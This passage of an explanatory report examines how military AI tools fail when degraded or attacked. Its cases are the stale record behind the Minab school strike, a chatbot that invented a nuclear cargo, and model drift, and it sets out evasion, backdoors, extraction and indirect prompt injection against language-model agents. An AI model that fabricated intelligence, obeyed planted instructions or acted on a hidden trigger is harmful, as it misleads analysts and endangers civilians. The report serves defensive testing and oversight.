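DoD Directive 3000.09, the department's policy on autonomy in weapons, limits these choices. Semi-autonomous weapons engage only targets that an operator has selected. The directive's first edition, from 2012, required those on uncrewed platforms to be designed so that they would not select and engage new targets by themselves when communications were degraded or lost. The January 2023 edition requires a weapon to complete an engagement within the time and area that its commander and operator intended. If it cannot, it must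 end the engagement or get further input from the operator, and if the link is down, it can only end the engagement.

Neither rule bans weapons that fight without a communications link. The directive allows autonomous weapons, which select and engage targets without further human action once activated, although many need senior officials' approval before development and again before fielding. The 2012 clause prohibited a weapon from becoming autonomous merely because somebody had jammed its radio.

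Suppose an operator selects a truck and the link then fails. If the drone hits that truck, it has engaged a target that a person selected. If the truck drives through smoke and the drone locks on to a similar truck on the other side, it has in effect selected a new target, although its software may record no change. The rule is clear, but whether a drone follows it depends on how well its software can tell one truck from another.

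### How jamming in Ukraine changed the designs

The war in Ukraine has made this problem urgent. Both sides use large numbers of small attack drones, which pilots steer by live video. Jammers near the target can cut the video in the last few hundred metres, when the pilot needs it most. The drone is also flying low by then, so hills and buildings can block the signal even without jamming.

Designers have tried several ways to keep drones working despite jamming. Radios that hop between frequencies force the enemy to jam a wider band. Some drones trail a thin fibre-optic cable, which a radio jammer cannot affect, but the cable adds weight, limits range and can snag. Others carry a small computer that recognises the target in the camera image. The pilot marks a vehicle while the link still works, and the computer steers the drone for the rest of the flight. Similar software can replace satellite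 navigation by comparing the ground below with stored images.

When jamming cuts the link to the pilot, a drone without onboard autonomy usually misses, and the pilot knows from the dead screen that something went wrong. Onboard autonomy makes the drone more likely to hit something, but the pilot cannot call off the attack if an ambulance pulls up beside the target. The software may also shift its lock to the wrong vehicle, and the pilot may never find out.

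For an army losing most of its drones to jamming, the trade may well be worth it, especially against a tank in an open field with no civilians nearby. The trade is much harder to defend in a town. Daniels sees the same value in weapons that keep track of a target after losing contact with their operator, but he warns that the technology is advancing faster than the testing and training that would let troops trust it. He recommends testing AI in battlefield conditions it was not trained on.

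### PACE plans and shared dependencies

Like a drone designer, a headquarters must decide before an outage what to do during one. Armies commonly do this with a PACE plan, which lists primary, alternate, contingency and emergency methods. Each switch from one method to the next should have a trigger, such as ten minutes without an update, so that staff do not spend an hour trying to restore their preferred method.

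Take an invented brigade headquarters that has to send target assignments to its artillery. Its primary method is an AI tool that ranks the targets and sends the assignments. The alternate is an older targeting program without AI. The contingency is a chat room in which officers type the assignments themselves, and the emergency method is a soldier on a motorcycle with a written message. Suppose that each method is unavailable on 10% of days. If the four fail independently, the chance that all of them fail on the same day is

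0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.0001, or 0.01%.

That is one day in 10,000, or about one day in 27 years. Few commanders would worry about it.

Now suppose that the AI tool, the older program and the chat room all use the same satellite link, and that each is unavailable exactly when the link is. The link fails on 10% of days and takes all three with it. Only the motorcycle is still independent, so the chance of losing everything is

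0.1 × 0.1 = 0.01, or 1%.

All four methods in the plan now fail together on three or four days a year, a hundred times as often as before, although each is as reliable as it was. Adding a fifth method over the same link would not reduce this. Moving the chat room to a separate radio that also fails on 10% of days would cut it to 0.1% of days.

Even 1% understates the risk in a war, because it is an average over the year and an enemy chooses when to attack. If the enemy jams the link at the start of an attack, the first three methods are lost, leaving only the motorcycle, which has a 10% chance of failing. That chance may be higher, since the same attack could block the road.

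The shared dependency could also be a data store used by both the AI tool and the older program, or a single generator that powers the whole headquarters. Having eight new AI vendors protects the department well against a dispute with one of them, but if users reach the models through Maven, a Maven outage cuts off all of them at once. Planners can find many of these weak points by listing what each method needs, including power, data, links and people, and looking for anything that appears more than once. People are easy to overlook, but the motorcycle is useful only if somebody in the headquarters can still choose the targets by hand.

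## When the AI works only in part

Users have little reason to switch to their fallback while an AI tool is still producing output. If the tool has failed without warning, staff keep working at their normal pace and may act on a mistake before anyone checks for one.

A partly working tool can still be better than none. Suppose a damaged recognition model finds 14 of 20 launchers, while analysts working by hand would find eight in the same time. A commander who knows about the damage should probably keep using the model and have people check its results. One who doesn't know may send aircraft after harmless trucks and then move troops through an area where the six missed launchers remain.

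### Why a failing tool can look busy

In a hypothetical example, a model examines 1,000 objects in drone video, of which 20 are targets and 980 are harmless. In clear air, it detects 95% of the targets and wrongly flags 1% of the harmless objects. Analysts therefore see 19 correct alerts and about ten false ones, so about 66% of the alerts are correct.

Dust then settles on the lens. The detection rate falls to 70% and the false-alarm rate rises to 5%, which produces 14 correct alerts and 49 false ones. Only about 22% of the alerts are correct. The last column of the table shows the results if the false-alarm rate rises only to 1.5%.

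| | Clear air | Dust | Dust, fewer false alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detection rate | 95% | 70% | 70% |
| False-alarm rate | 1% | 5% | 1.5% |
| Correct alerts | 19 | 14 | 14 |
| False alerts | about 10 | 49 | about 15 |
| All alerts | about 29 | 63 | about 29 |
| Share of alerts that are right | 66% | 22% | 49% |
| Missed targets | 1 | 6 | 6 |

Only 14 of the 63 alerts are real targets, but the screen doesn't look broken. The obvious explanation for seeing 63 alerts instead of 29 is that more enemy vehicles have arrived, and an analyst who still assumes that 66% of alerts are right would estimate that about 42 are real.

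The share of correct alerts falls so far because harmless objects outnumber targets by 49 to one. Raising the false-alarm rate by four percentage points adds 39 false alerts, almost twice the number of targets in the area. If the same model were used in the same dust at a vehicle depot where 200 of the 1,000 objects were targets, about 78% of its alerts would be correct.

A sudden jump in alerts might make somebody suspicious, but in the variant with fewer false alarms, the total stays at about 29, even though half of the alerts are now wrong and the model misses six targets instead of one. Staff who only count alerts would not notice the change, so they have to check some of the model's answers against another source.

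Analysts can check alerts fairly quickly. If they check 20 at random, they should find about 13 correct in clear air and four or five in the dustiest case, a difference that is easy to notice. Missed targets are much harder to find because the model has not marked them. In the dustiest case, six targets lie among 937 unmarked objects, and an analyst who checks 100 of those at random will find none of the six about half the time.

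### Missing, late and unfamiliar inputs

Partial function has many causes besides dust on a lens, including the loss of an input. Suppose a model combines images from an ordinary camera and a heat camera, and the heat camera fails. If the software fills the gap with zeros, the model may treat every vehicle as cold and label working launchers as decoys. If the software repeats the last heat image, the model may detect a hot engine where a truck stood ten minutes ago.

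Engineers can reduce the problem by switching off one camera at random during training, so that the model learns to work with only the other. The display still has to show when a camera has failed. Otherwise the model may perform well enough on one camera that nobody repairs the other, and the next camera failure will leave it with none.

Late data are harder to spot because every item was once true. A launcher driving at 60 kilometres an hour can be 20 kilometres away by the time a headquarters receives a twenty-minute-old picture of it. The old picture looks new if the display shows when it arrived but not when it was taken.

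A model can also receive complete, current data and still do badly because the scene differs from its training pictures. A model learns whatever patterns help it tell its training examples apart, and some of these may have little to do with the object itself. If most of the launchers in its training pictures stood in desert sand, it may have learned to rely partly on their tyre tracks. In snow or on a paved road those tracks disappear, and the model may miss a launcher that a human would recognise at once. An adversary can create unfamiliar inputs on purpose, but a change of weather or country can cause the same failure.

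### The target record for the school in Minab

US forces had several chances to correct an old record before the strike on the primary school in Minab on 28 February. Human Rights Watch's *Iran* (2026) cites a March New York Times report that Central Command officers had created the target coordinates from outdated data supplied by the Defense Intelligence Agency. Two sources gave Reuters a similar account (*US may have struck Iranian girls' school after using outdated targeting data*).

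Straight Arrow News' *US commanders ignored warnings before approving strike that hit Iranian school* describes satellite images from 2013 in which the school and the neighbouring Revolutionary Guard base formed one compound. By 2016, images showed a fence between them and a separate entrance for the school. An analyst reported changes at the site in 2019 but entered them in a system that was not connected to the official targeting database, according to Outlook India's *Outdated Intelligence, Stale Imagery*, which draws on a Washington Post report. The people who built the target list therefore did not see the correction, which had existed for more than six years.

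CNN reported in July that the targeting software had also marked some Iranian records as out of date and in need of review, and that senior commanders had approved some strikes anyway. Two of CNN's sources said the commanders did so for "expediency", according to Straight Arrow News. *US officers ignored intelligence alerts before fatal school strike in Iran* (Aydogan, 2026) reports that much of the intelligence behind the war's first targets was more than ten years old. Analysts had updated mobile and more threatening sites first. That order makes sense for launchers, which move, but records of fixed sites can also go out of date, as when a building becomes a school.

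If CNN's sources are right, the failure was only partly silent. The software warned that records were old, but commanders could not learn from that warning that one of the buildings was now a school. If many targets carried the same warning, it would also have done little to help them identify the most dangerous record. CNN also linked the strike to cuts in Central Command's team for preventing civilian harm, which had shrunk from ten people to one.

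AI's role is less clear. Early reports did not settle it, but according to Outlook India, the Washington Post reported that Pentagon investigators had named excessive reliance on AI-assisted targeting as one cause, along with the old intelligence and satellite images. Central Command's staff relied heavily on Maven and apparently expected it to catch outdated or inconsistent intelligence. Palantir replied that it was not responsible for the underlying data or for finding flaws in it, and that there was no evidence of a fault in its software.

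Both claims could be true, because Maven may have done everything Palantir had promised while its users relied on a check it did not perform. None of these accounts says that an AI model picked the school as a target. MARS, one of the two databases that held the old intelligence, is itself an AI-powered platform, but the reports do not attribute the error to its AI. Most of the detail comes from anonymous sources, and the Pentagon had not published its findings when CNN reported in July.

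A stricter rule might have prevented the strike. The software could refuse to pass on any target whose record was older than a set limit until someone reviewed it. Suppose 500 of the first day's 1,000 targets had each needed a half-hour review. That would have taken 250 hours, or 25 hours each for ten analysts, which seems manageable even for a command in a hurry. The review would have helped only if the analysts had looked at new images or searched the other systems, because the official record would still have described a military site.

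### Smaller models and ageing models

Old data can cause a sound model to give wrong answers, but the model itself may also be weaker than its users suppose. When the link to a data centre fails, a headquarters may switch to a smaller model on its own computers. A language model with 70 billion parameters, the numbers it learns in training, needs about 140 gigabytes of memory if each number takes up two bytes. Rounding the numbers to half a byte each reduces this to 35 gigabytes but usually makes the model somewhat less accurate. A model with eight billion parameters, rounded in the same way, needs about 4 gigabytes and can run on a laptop.

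The small model may be a sensible fallback because it keeps working when the link is down. But it generally contains less knowledge and makes more mistakes on rare subjects, and its text may be just as fluent as the large model's. If output from both appears in the same window with the same layout, an analyst can't easily tell which model produced a summary. The display should name the model in use, and testers should give the small model its own baseline rather than assume the large model's results apply to it.

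A recognition model can also become less accurate after a force fields it, because the enemy may repaint its vehicles or buy new ones that don't match the model's training data. Engineers call this decline drift. *Software-Defined Defence* (Sofia, Mendez et al., 2026), a white paper from the German research institute fortiss, describes a mismatch between military hardware, which armed forces buy over decades, and the AI models on it, which may need updates within hours or days.

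Drift is easy to overlook because each step is small. If a model starts with a detection rate of 95% and loses two percentage points a month, the rate falls to 71% after a year. An analyst who compares this week with last week will see a change of about half a point, which could easily be chance. The decline becomes obvious only when somebody compares the current rate with the original one.

Frequent updates can correct drift, but an update can also introduce a fault. A model updated to recognise a new launcher may become worse at recognising an old one. If a force updates its model every week but fully tests it once a year, it will use most versions without a full test.

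### The cargo that a chatbot invented

Language models can also fail when all their inputs arrive on time. A language model writes by repeatedly choosing a likely next piece of text, given the text so far. Likely statements are often true, because the model has learned from much accurate writing. But nothing in this basic process checks whether a statement is true, so when the model lacks a fact, it may make up a plausible one, which AI researchers call hallucination.

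In spring 2026, during the war with Iran, an intelligence report circulated in the US military stating that a Chinese ship in the Middle East was carrying parts for a nuclear weapons programme. Lillis and Cohen (2026) described the incident for CNN in September in *US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report*. Armed personnel were preparing to board the ship and aircraft were already in the air when officials took a closer look, according to *How an AI chatbot’s false nuclear warning almost triggered US-China war* in The Indian Express, which cites CNN's four sources. The officials found that a chatbot had misidentified the cargo.

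A Special Operations Command analyst had asked the chatbot about intelligence on the ship's manifest, or cargo list. The analyst then used AI again to turn the answer into an intelligence report and sent it out. That second step may have done as much harm as the first. A claim about nuclear parts that is plainly a chatbot's answer in a chat window looks like a trained analyst's work in a standard report, unless the report marks which statements came from a model and which documents support them.

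Accounts of CNN's story differ on how the chatbot got its information. According to Hindustan Times' *How AI ‘almost started a war’ between US and China*, the chatbot combined public information with secret signals intelligence, such as intercepted communications, from government holdings. According to The Indian Express, the analyst gave it this mixture. The remedy depends on which account is right. If the chatbot searched government records itself, engineers could make it list every document it used. If the analyst chose the material, the error may have come partly from something the analyst left out.

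CNN could not establish whether the chatbot was a commercial or government product. The difference may matter less than it seems, because a former senior official told CNN that the internal tools were "mostly just copies of the commercial stuff wearing lipstick". A government tool can protect secrets better than a public one, but it can still make up false information, such as a cargo.

One anonymous source told CNN that the report "almost started a war". That is one person's judgement, and neither the Pentagon nor Special Operations Command Pacific, the Hawaii headquarters where the underlying intelligence originated, responded to CNN. The boarding might have ended with an embarrassed apology to China, but an armed boarding of a Chinese ship is a serious risk to take over cargo that a chatbot made up.

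Analysts misread manifests long before chatbots existed, and one of CNN's sources said that AI simply helps people reach a bad conclusion faster, The Indian Express reports. On that view, the main fault was that nobody checked the claim before the report went out. Speed still makes the missing check more harmful, and some intelligence officials told CNN that AI was adding to the pressure on analysts to produce and share information quickly.

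People caught this error, but only after aircraft had taken off. Another source said that similar hallucinations had occurred elsewhere in the intelligence community. These accounts are not enough to estimate how often hallucinations occur, because they omit the number of correct AI-assisted reports and any false reports that nobody caught.

CNN's sources said the government has no single standard for verifying what such AI tools produce. Without one, a unit whose tool invents a nuclear cargo can record this as an ordinary error and the tool as working normally.

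### Gradual and sudden decline

Graceful degradation gives users time to adapt only if somebody measures the decline and tells them. If a recognition model collapses within a minute, analysts will probably notice that their screen is nearly empty. A model whose detection rate falls from 90% to 70% over several hours may do more damage in total.

A tool can combine the advantages of both if it steps down through a series of modes and announces each one. For example, it might name the type of each vehicle when two cameras are working, but only mark vehicles when one is. If its performance fell below a set standard, it could remove all its boxes and show only the video. Users would lose some help at each step, but they would know which help was gone.

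An average can make a sudden failure look gradual. Suppose an enemy has 90 launchers of an old type and ten of a new type, and a model finds 95% of each. The enemy then covers the new launchers with netting that hides them from the model. The model still finds about 86 of the old launchers but none of the new ones. Its overall rate falls only from 95% to 86%, even though it can no longer find what may be the enemy's best weapon. Testers can avoid this problem by reporting results for each type of target.

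### How a system might notice its own decline

The simplest checks do not involve AI. Software can flag pictures older than a set limit, count the cameras that are still sending, and warn users when a feed stops. These checks would catch many of the missing and late inputs, but not a model's errors in reading a recent, sharp picture.

Engineers often use the model's own confidence for that. A model is well calibrated if its confidence matches how often it is right, so that out of 100 boxes marked "90% launcher", about 90 contain launchers. If only 60 do, the model is overconfident by 30 percentage points. Engineers can use pictures with known answers to adjust the scores until they match the model's accuracy, but the adjustment may not hold in conditions that those pictures do not cover.

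Confidence scores are therefore least reliable when users most need them. Many recognition models divide 100% of their confidence among a fixed list of labels. If the only labels are launcher, tank and truck, the model has to split its confidence among those three even when the camera shows a combine harvester. A score of "90% launcher" may then mean only that the harvester looks more like a launcher than like a tank or a truck. A language model's statement of its own confidence has a similar weakness, because that statement is also generated text.

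Another approach is to detect unfamiliar inputs with a separate program, which measures how much each new picture differs from the training pictures and gives a warning when the difference passes a threshold. Suppose that such a detector flags 90% of unfamiliar pictures and 5% of familiar ones, and that 100 of the 10,000 pictures on a normal day are unfamiliar. The detector would flag 90 of those, along with 495 familiar ones. Only 15% of its 585 daily warnings would be right, and analysts would soon stop reading them.

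The same detector could be useful if it reported the share of pictures it had flagged instead of interrupting for each one. In a dust storm that made half the pictures unfamiliar, that share would jump from about 6% to 48%, too large a change to mistake for normal variation. Even so, the flags would not reliably show where the model is wrong. The model may correctly identify a truck in an unfamiliar colour, and it may mistake an ordinary fuel tanker for a launcher in a picture that the detector does not flag.

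Staff can also test the model daily on 200 stored pictures that it handled correctly the week before. If it fails, something in the software has probably broken. This test will not reveal drift caused by a new enemy vehicle, because the stored pictures predate the vehicle. To find that kind of drift, somebody has to keep collecting recent pictures and labelling them by hand.

Detecting a decline is useful only if it triggers a response. In runtime assurance, a monitor checks the system in use and hands control to a simpler, verified fallback when the system crosses a limit. For example, if a drone steered by AI drops below 50 metres, a basic autopilot takes over and climbs. The autopilot might return control to the AI only at 80 metres, so that control does not switch back and forth around the 50-metre limit. Engineers can test the monitor and the autopilot thoroughly because both have few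 functions.

This kind of monitoring works well for height, which an instrument can measure, but less well for a targeting tool. To judge whether a box drawn on an image contains a launcher, the monitor would have to recognise launchers better than the model it checks. It can instead check whether conditions are still within the operating envelope, for example by tracking dust, the age of the data and the share of unfamiliar pictures. When one of these measures crosses a limit, the tool can stop making suggestions and leave the work to analysts, who need more time to take over than an autopilot does.

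Sofia and colleagues consider runtime monitoring a way to achieve graceful degradation. They argue that civilian industries have already proved many of the methods that software-based defence needs, but that these methods still need validation in contested conditions. Their institute offers to be a partner in this work and so has an interest in seeing it funded, but their timetable is cautious, with an open benchmark for robustness between 2027 and 2029 and validation in realistic operations by 2030.

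A monitor also needs information independent of the system it watches. If both use the same blocked camera, both may miss the same launcher. A monitor that compared the Minab target with the official database would have found a match, because the analyst's note about the site was in another system.

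## When the AI is compromised or under attack

Dust, delayed images and outdated records degrade an AI tool accidentally. An adversary can try to cause the errors that would most harm a mission, and can often hide what caused them.

### How compromise differs from attack

A system is compromised when an adversary has altered or controls its data, model, software or access, and it stays compromised until somebody repairs it. An attack is an activity that may fail and eventually stops. Suppose an adversary slips false pictures into a training collection in March, engineers train a launcher-recognition model on them in April, and the adversary exploits the model's flaw in October. The model is compromised all summer, even though nobody is attacking it then.

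The distinction matters most for recovery. A radio link works again once an enemy stops jamming it, but false records remain in a data store after the intruder leaves. Restoring the model from a backup may not help, because any copy that engineers saved after training it on the false records has the same defect.

Many attacks never produce a compromise. A firewall may block them, or they may work entirely from outside, as a decoy does.

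*Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), a taxonomy from the US standards agency NIST, sorts attacks partly by the attacker's goal, which may be to make a system unavailable, make it give wrong answers or extract secrets from it. It also sorts them by what the attacker must control. An enemy can fool a camera with paint, but planting a defect in a model requires access to its training data, its code or its supplier.

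### Evasion

Evasion, such as the wooden decoy, can make a launcher disappear from the commander's map or a harmless truck appear on it as a target. A person watching the same video will often recognise the vehicle at once, so analysts who still watch some of the raw footage are a safeguard.

An attacker can fool a model without having a copy of it. According to Vassilev and colleagues, recent methods can find a deceptive input with fewer than 1,000 queries to a model whose workings are secret. An attacker who cannot query the model at all can practise on a substitute, because inputs that fool one model often fool others trained for the same task. One pattern may therefore defeat recognition software that a force has bought from two different companies.

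Real attackers often use cruder methods than researchers do. The taxonomy describes a study of a commercial detector of fraudulent web pages, in which researchers found 100 evasion attempts among 4,600 pages the detector had marked as uncertain. The attackers had cropped, masked or blurred images instead of computing an ideal pattern. The military equivalent is probably a net or a wooden decoy, which testers would miss if they tried only computed patterns.

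### Poisoning and backdoors

Testers will usually notice data poisoning that damages the whole model, because its score on ordinary test pictures drops. Targeted poisoning is harder to notice because it changes the model's answers for only a few chosen inputs. A model that has learned to ignore one rare type of launcher may score only a fraction of a percentage point lower overall, which testers could mistake for random variation.

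A backdoor is even harder to find. The attacker trains the model to behave normally until its input contains a particular pattern, called the trigger, and then to give an answer the attacker chose. Vassilev and colleagues report that researchers built the first backdoor in 2017, and that others have since used everyday objects such as sunglasses and earrings to trigger backdoors in face-recognition systems.

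Suppose a backdoored model labels any vehicle with a certain roof marking as a civilian bus. On 10,000 test pictures without the marking, it can score as well as a clean model. Suppose also that the marking turns up by chance in one picture in a million. The probability that at least one of the 10,000 test pictures contains it is

1 − (1 − 0.000001)^10,000 ≈ 0.01, or 1%.

Even in that unlikely case, testers would probably not notice anything odd, because the marked vehicle would only raise the model's mistakes on the test set from, say, 500 to 501. If the enemy then painted the marking on every launcher in wartime, a model that scored 95% in testing would find none of them.

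An attacker can hide a backdoor from independent test data without seeing them. Testing can reveal the backdoor only if the test set contains its trigger, and almost no set will, because the attacker can choose a trigger that nobody would think to include.

Engineers can instead search the training data for suspicious examples, try to reconstruct the trigger, or inspect the finished model. Each method has gaps. Searching the data works better when the attacker has poisoned a lot of it, and many reconstruction methods assume that the trigger is a fixed pattern. According to the taxonomy, one group of researchers also found that nobody can tell a backdoor from a natural feature of the data without further assumptions about the attack. For example, a model that learned by accident that tyre tracks mean "launcher" could be identical to one that somebody deliberately taught to make that association.

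However, a backdoor is difficult to use. The attacker has to gain access to the training process, often years in advance, and later put the trigger in front of the right camera. Vassilev and colleagues consider poisoning hard to carry out in the real world, and the cases they list involved systems that kept learning from outsiders, such as Microsoft's chatbot Tay and Google's spam filter. A military recogniser that engineers update every week with fresh battlefield video is similarly exposed, because the enemy decides what its own vehicles look like in that video. Frequent updates correct drift, but they also give an adversary more chances to influence the model.

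### Extraction

In model extraction, an attacker learns how a model works, usually by sending it many queries and studying the answers. The attacker generally cannot make an exact copy, but an approximate one may be good enough for practising attacks. In war, an enemy can get a model carried on a drone more simply, by recovering a drone that has crashed.

Extraction does not affect the mission on the day it happens. The model still works, its files are unchanged, and none of the four states in the WARP Act's definition applies once the attacker has finished. But the enemy can now test decoys and patterns on the extracted model without time pressure and bring only the successful ones to the battlefield. Related attacks reveal what was in the training data, and so could show an enemy which of its vehicles the other side has photographed.

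A unit that loses a drone behind enemy lines should therefore probably tell whoever maintains the model, even if the drone itself was cheap.

### Instructions hidden in documents

Language models have a distinct weakness because they receive instructions and reading material as one stream of text. If an attacker plants an instruction in a document, the model may follow it. Researchers call this indirect prompt injection. An analyst who asks for a summary of the document can trigger the attack without making a mistake or ever seeing the planted text.

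Vassilev and colleagues report that researchers have used the technique to make models summarise sources wrongly, leave sources out, leak private data or stop giving useful answers. For a headquarters, a missing source may be the worst of these, because an analyst can check a surprising claim about an air-defence site but has no reason to check a site that the summary leaves out. The false report of nuclear parts on a Chinese ship came from a chatbot's error, but an adversary who could place text among the documents a chatbot reads might try to produce a similar report deliberately.

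AI agents can cause wider damage because they can act as well as write. An agent that obeys a planted instruction might send files to an outsider or pass the instruction on to other agents. *Exploring Potential Prompt Injection Attacks in Federated Military LLMs and Their Mitigation* (2025) warns that the effects of one injection could spread through an entire federated system, in which several parties, such as allied forces, build a shared model without pooling their data.

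There is less evidence for these attacks on military decision-support tools than for attacks on image recognition. The demonstrations in the NIST taxonomy used civilian products such as internet-connected chatbots and email assistants. They show that the attack is possible, but not how often it would succeed against a tool like Maven, which reads from classified networks that an outsider cannot easily write to. An adversary's text can still reach those networks, because intelligence staff deliberately collect documents, messages and web pages that adversaries wrote.

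AgentDojo, a civilian test environment, gives AI agents ordinary tasks, plants malicious instructions in the data that their tools return, and measures how often the agents follow those instructions. A military version could plant the instructions in invented intelligence reports.

No current defence stops every injection, so Vassilev and colleagues suggest designing systems on the assumption that some will succeed. For example, engineers could let one model read captured documents but not send messages, and have a second model send messages without seeing the documents. The second model must receive only simple, fixed fields from the first, such as a place and a date, because free text would carry the planted instruction with it.

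### Why fault statistics do not carry over

Engineers usually describe ordinary faults with an average. Let c be a condition, such as a particular combination of light, angle and paint. Let p(c) be the probability that it occurs, and let L(c) be the loss, which is 1 if the model errs in that condition and 0 if it does not. Then

average loss = Σ p(c) × L(c), added up over all conditions.

An enemy who can create a condition on demand does not have to wait for it to occur. If A is the set of conditions that the enemy can create, then

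worst-case loss = the largest L(c) for any c in A.

Take a model that faces 100 equally likely conditions and errs in only one of them, when a launcher is under striped netting and the camera is directly overhead. Its average loss is 1 in 100, or 1%. If the enemy can recreate that condition, the worst-case loss is 1, and the model errs every time. Suppose the enemy gets the netting right only nine times in ten and otherwise leaves the model facing its normal conditions. The error rate is then

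0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 0.01 = 0.901, or about 90%.

The model is the same in the 1% and 90% cases. The result depends on what is in A, which testers can only estimate. If the model did badly only during a solar eclipse, the worst-case loss would be zero, because the enemy could not create that condition.

Vassilev and colleagues treat accuracy as average-case performance and robustness as worst-case performance, and warn that designers often have to give up some of one to gain the other. Training an image model on deceptive examples, for instance, usually makes it somewhat less accurate on normal images. A programme office that compares models only on average accuracy may therefore choose the one that is easiest to attack.

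The worst case also depends on whether the enemy must use one pattern for every picture or can fit a new one to each. Shrestha, Mahima and Perera (2026), in *Printability-Constrained Adversarial Decals for Near-Nadir Aerial Perception*, compared the two approaches in 24 simulated overhead views of pickup trucks. A single printable roof decal, designed to work on many vehicles, defeated the model in 42% of the views. Decals fitted to each view separately defeated it in all 24. The researchers treat the second result as an upper limit, not a practical attack, because an enemy would have to know exactly what the drone's camera was about to see. Commanders need to know which kind of attack a test used, because a 100% failure rate against decals fitted to each view could make a usable tool look worthless.

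Fault statistics mislead in other ways too. A generator that has run for 300 days without failing will probably run tomorrow, but an enemy may save an attack for the first day of an offensive, so 300 days without an attack are weak evidence of safety. Attackers also adapt to fixes, whereas a repaired generator stays repaired. The NIST taxonomy reports that one group of researchers got past ten methods for detecting deceptive inputs and another defeated 13 published defences. The designers of those defences had typically tested them against attacks that were too weak.

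### Experiments with printed patterns

Researchers still disagree about how well these attacks work outside a computer. The public experiments closest to military image recognition used printed patterns on civilian vehicles viewed from above.

Woo and Lee (2026), in *Digital-to-Physical Transfer of Adversarial Patches for Aerial Vehicle Detection*, report results for three cars, filmed from about 40 metres above a side street and from a drone about 60 metres above a car park. The attacker had full knowledge of the detector, an older model called YOLOv3, and computed the pattern that most reduced the detector's confidence that a car was present. The attacker then printed the pattern on a sheet of about 1.2 by 0.8 metres and placed it on the car's roof.

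In the side street, the roof patterns cut the detector's average confidence to between 20% and 34% of its normal level. The car park results varied more, with 21% of normal confidence in one shaded run and 75% in one sunny run. In simulation, strips laid on the ground around the car had reduced confidence more than the roof pattern did. Outdoors, the roof pattern worked better, so a tester who had relied on the simulation would have prepared for the less effective attack.

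The software may still mark a car after the detector's confidence falls. If confidence drops from 90% to 30% and the software draws a box around anything above 25%, the analyst still sees the box. In simulation, Woo and Lee therefore also measured average precision, a score that combines how many cars the detector finds with how many of its boxes are right. The roof pattern reduced average precision from 56% to 6%.

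But a random pattern of the same size, with no optimisation, reduced it to 20%, so about 36 of the 50 lost percentage points could come from putting any such sheet on the roof. Woo and Lee credit the drop mainly to the optimised design, and their confidence measure supports this, since the optimised pattern cut confidence by 73% and the random one by 29%. But the first measure is closer to what an analyst would see, and on that measure the random sheet caused most of the drop. If that holds outdoors, an enemy could get much of the benefit without knowing anything about the model.

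Shrestha and colleagues tested a decal under stricter conditions. It could use only colours that a real printer had reproduced, had to fit on one flat panel of a vehicle, and could not depend on details too fine for the camera to capture. In simulation, they tested it on a model that outlines vehicles pixel by pixel. Viewed from nearly overhead, the decal succeeded on 69% of vehicles at heights of 19 to 30 metres, but on only 4% at 50 to 63 metres. It worked less well as the camera moved toward the side, and never worked when the camera was more than 60 degrees from vertical.

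Height matters because it leaves fewer pixels for each part of the decal, so a higher drone with a longer lens might be just as easy to fool. The type of model mattered even more. Against four detectors that draw boxes around objects, the decal outperformed an unoptimised decal of the same size by at most 2.6 percentage points.

The team then printed the decal, stuck it on two die-cast model vehicles and photographed each with and without it. The decal never worked in the 21 pairs of photographs that matched the simulated heights. This doesn't rule out the 12.1% success rate predicted in simulation, because 21 failures in a row are compatible with a true rate of up to 13.3%, at 95% confidence. The researchers say the result is not evidence about full-size vehicles outdoors.

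Training can help detectors resist such patterns. *ARMOR* (2026) describes a training method for aerial detectors and tests it with a printed pattern on the roof of a real car. An undefended detector's confidence fell to 0.01 on a scale from 0 to 1, while one given ordinary extra training kept 0.38 and the hardened detector kept 0.75. When the car's movement blurred the images, the scores were 0.11, 0.23 and 0.59 respectively, so the attack still worked on the undefended detector.

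In that test, however, the attacker designed the pattern using the original model, not the hardened one. An enemy who extracted or captured the hardened model could design a pattern against it, and the 0.75 result might no longer hold.

These results suggest that a well-informed attacker can probably hide a vehicle from a low-flying camera some of the time. They don't give planners a single success rate to use, because the attacks ranged from almost never working to working most of the time, depending on the camera's height, the light and the type of model. Launchers under trees also differ from cars in a street, and may be harder to recognise even before anyone attacks the model.

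### What DARPA has set out to test

DARPA, the US military's research agency, has pointed to the same gap between laboratory and battlefield. *SABER*, the page for its programme on the subject, states that such attacks "have not been practically demonstrated in operational settings". The statement dates from early 2025, when Military & Aerospace Electronics' *Military researchers eye project to assess vulnerabilities of artificial intelligence* reported it.

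If few people have looked, the lack of a demonstrated attack in the field is only weak evidence that the danger is mostly academic, even after more than ten years of published attacks. DARPA says that the ability to assess military AI already in service is limited, and concludes that the risks remain largely unknown. A successful attack might also stay secret or look like an ordinary miss.

DARPA's earlier programme, Guaranteeing AI Robustness against Deception (GARD), focused on defending models. Its researchers released datasets, software tools and a shared test environment so that others could try to break proposed defences, according to Homeland Security News Wire's *Aiding Evaluation of Adversarial AI Defenses*. Bruce Draper, who managed GARD, compared this with cryptography, where codes have become stronger because anyone may attack them.

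SABER (Securing Artificial Intelligence for Battlefield Effective Robustness) is meant to build a red team, a group that plays the adversary, to attack whole systems. Its targets are to be self-driving ground vehicles and drones that could enter service within one to three years. Contractors are to supply physical, cyber and electronic-warfare techniques, as well as attacks on the AI itself, according to Military & Aerospace Electronics' *How vulnerable is battlefield artificial intelligence (AI) to cyber and electronic warfare* (2025).

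The programme's manager, Lieutenant Colonel Nathaniel Bastian, thinks earlier work was "overly focused on the model". In SIGNAL Media's *DOD Agency Propelling the Evolution of AI Red Teaming*, he points out that an enemy can also manipulate the surroundings, the sensors and the data links. He told DARPA that nobody had fully explored how an adversary could combine such attacks to cause real harm. For instance, an enemy might jam a drone's link to its operator just before the drone reaches a vehicle with a deceptive pattern, so that nobody is watching when the pattern fools the software.

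Bastian told SIGNAL Media that the programme was planned to last about two years, with four months of planning, nine months of exercises against ground vehicles, and then a similar stage with drones. The team intends to establish baselines for both attackers and defenders in the first set of exercises. Companies had until 6 May 2025 to submit proposals. If work began that October, the ground-vehicle stage would end around November 2026 and the drone stage around August 2027.

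Even good results from SABER would answer only part of the question. Bastian contrasted its work on battlefield systems with the red-teaming that industry already does on large language models. Testers who found that a pattern can steer a robot truck off a track would learn little from it about whether a planted sentence can mislead a targeting staff.

### When to switch off a suspect tool

A headquarters that suspects a compromise cannot wait for research. It has to decide whether to keep using a tool that may be perfectly sound. Either choice can be a mistake. Let C be the cost of keeping a compromised tool, and B the cost of giving up a sound one. If p is the probability that the tool is compromised, the expected cost of keeping it is p × C, and the expected cost of switching it off is (1 − p) × B. Switching off is better when

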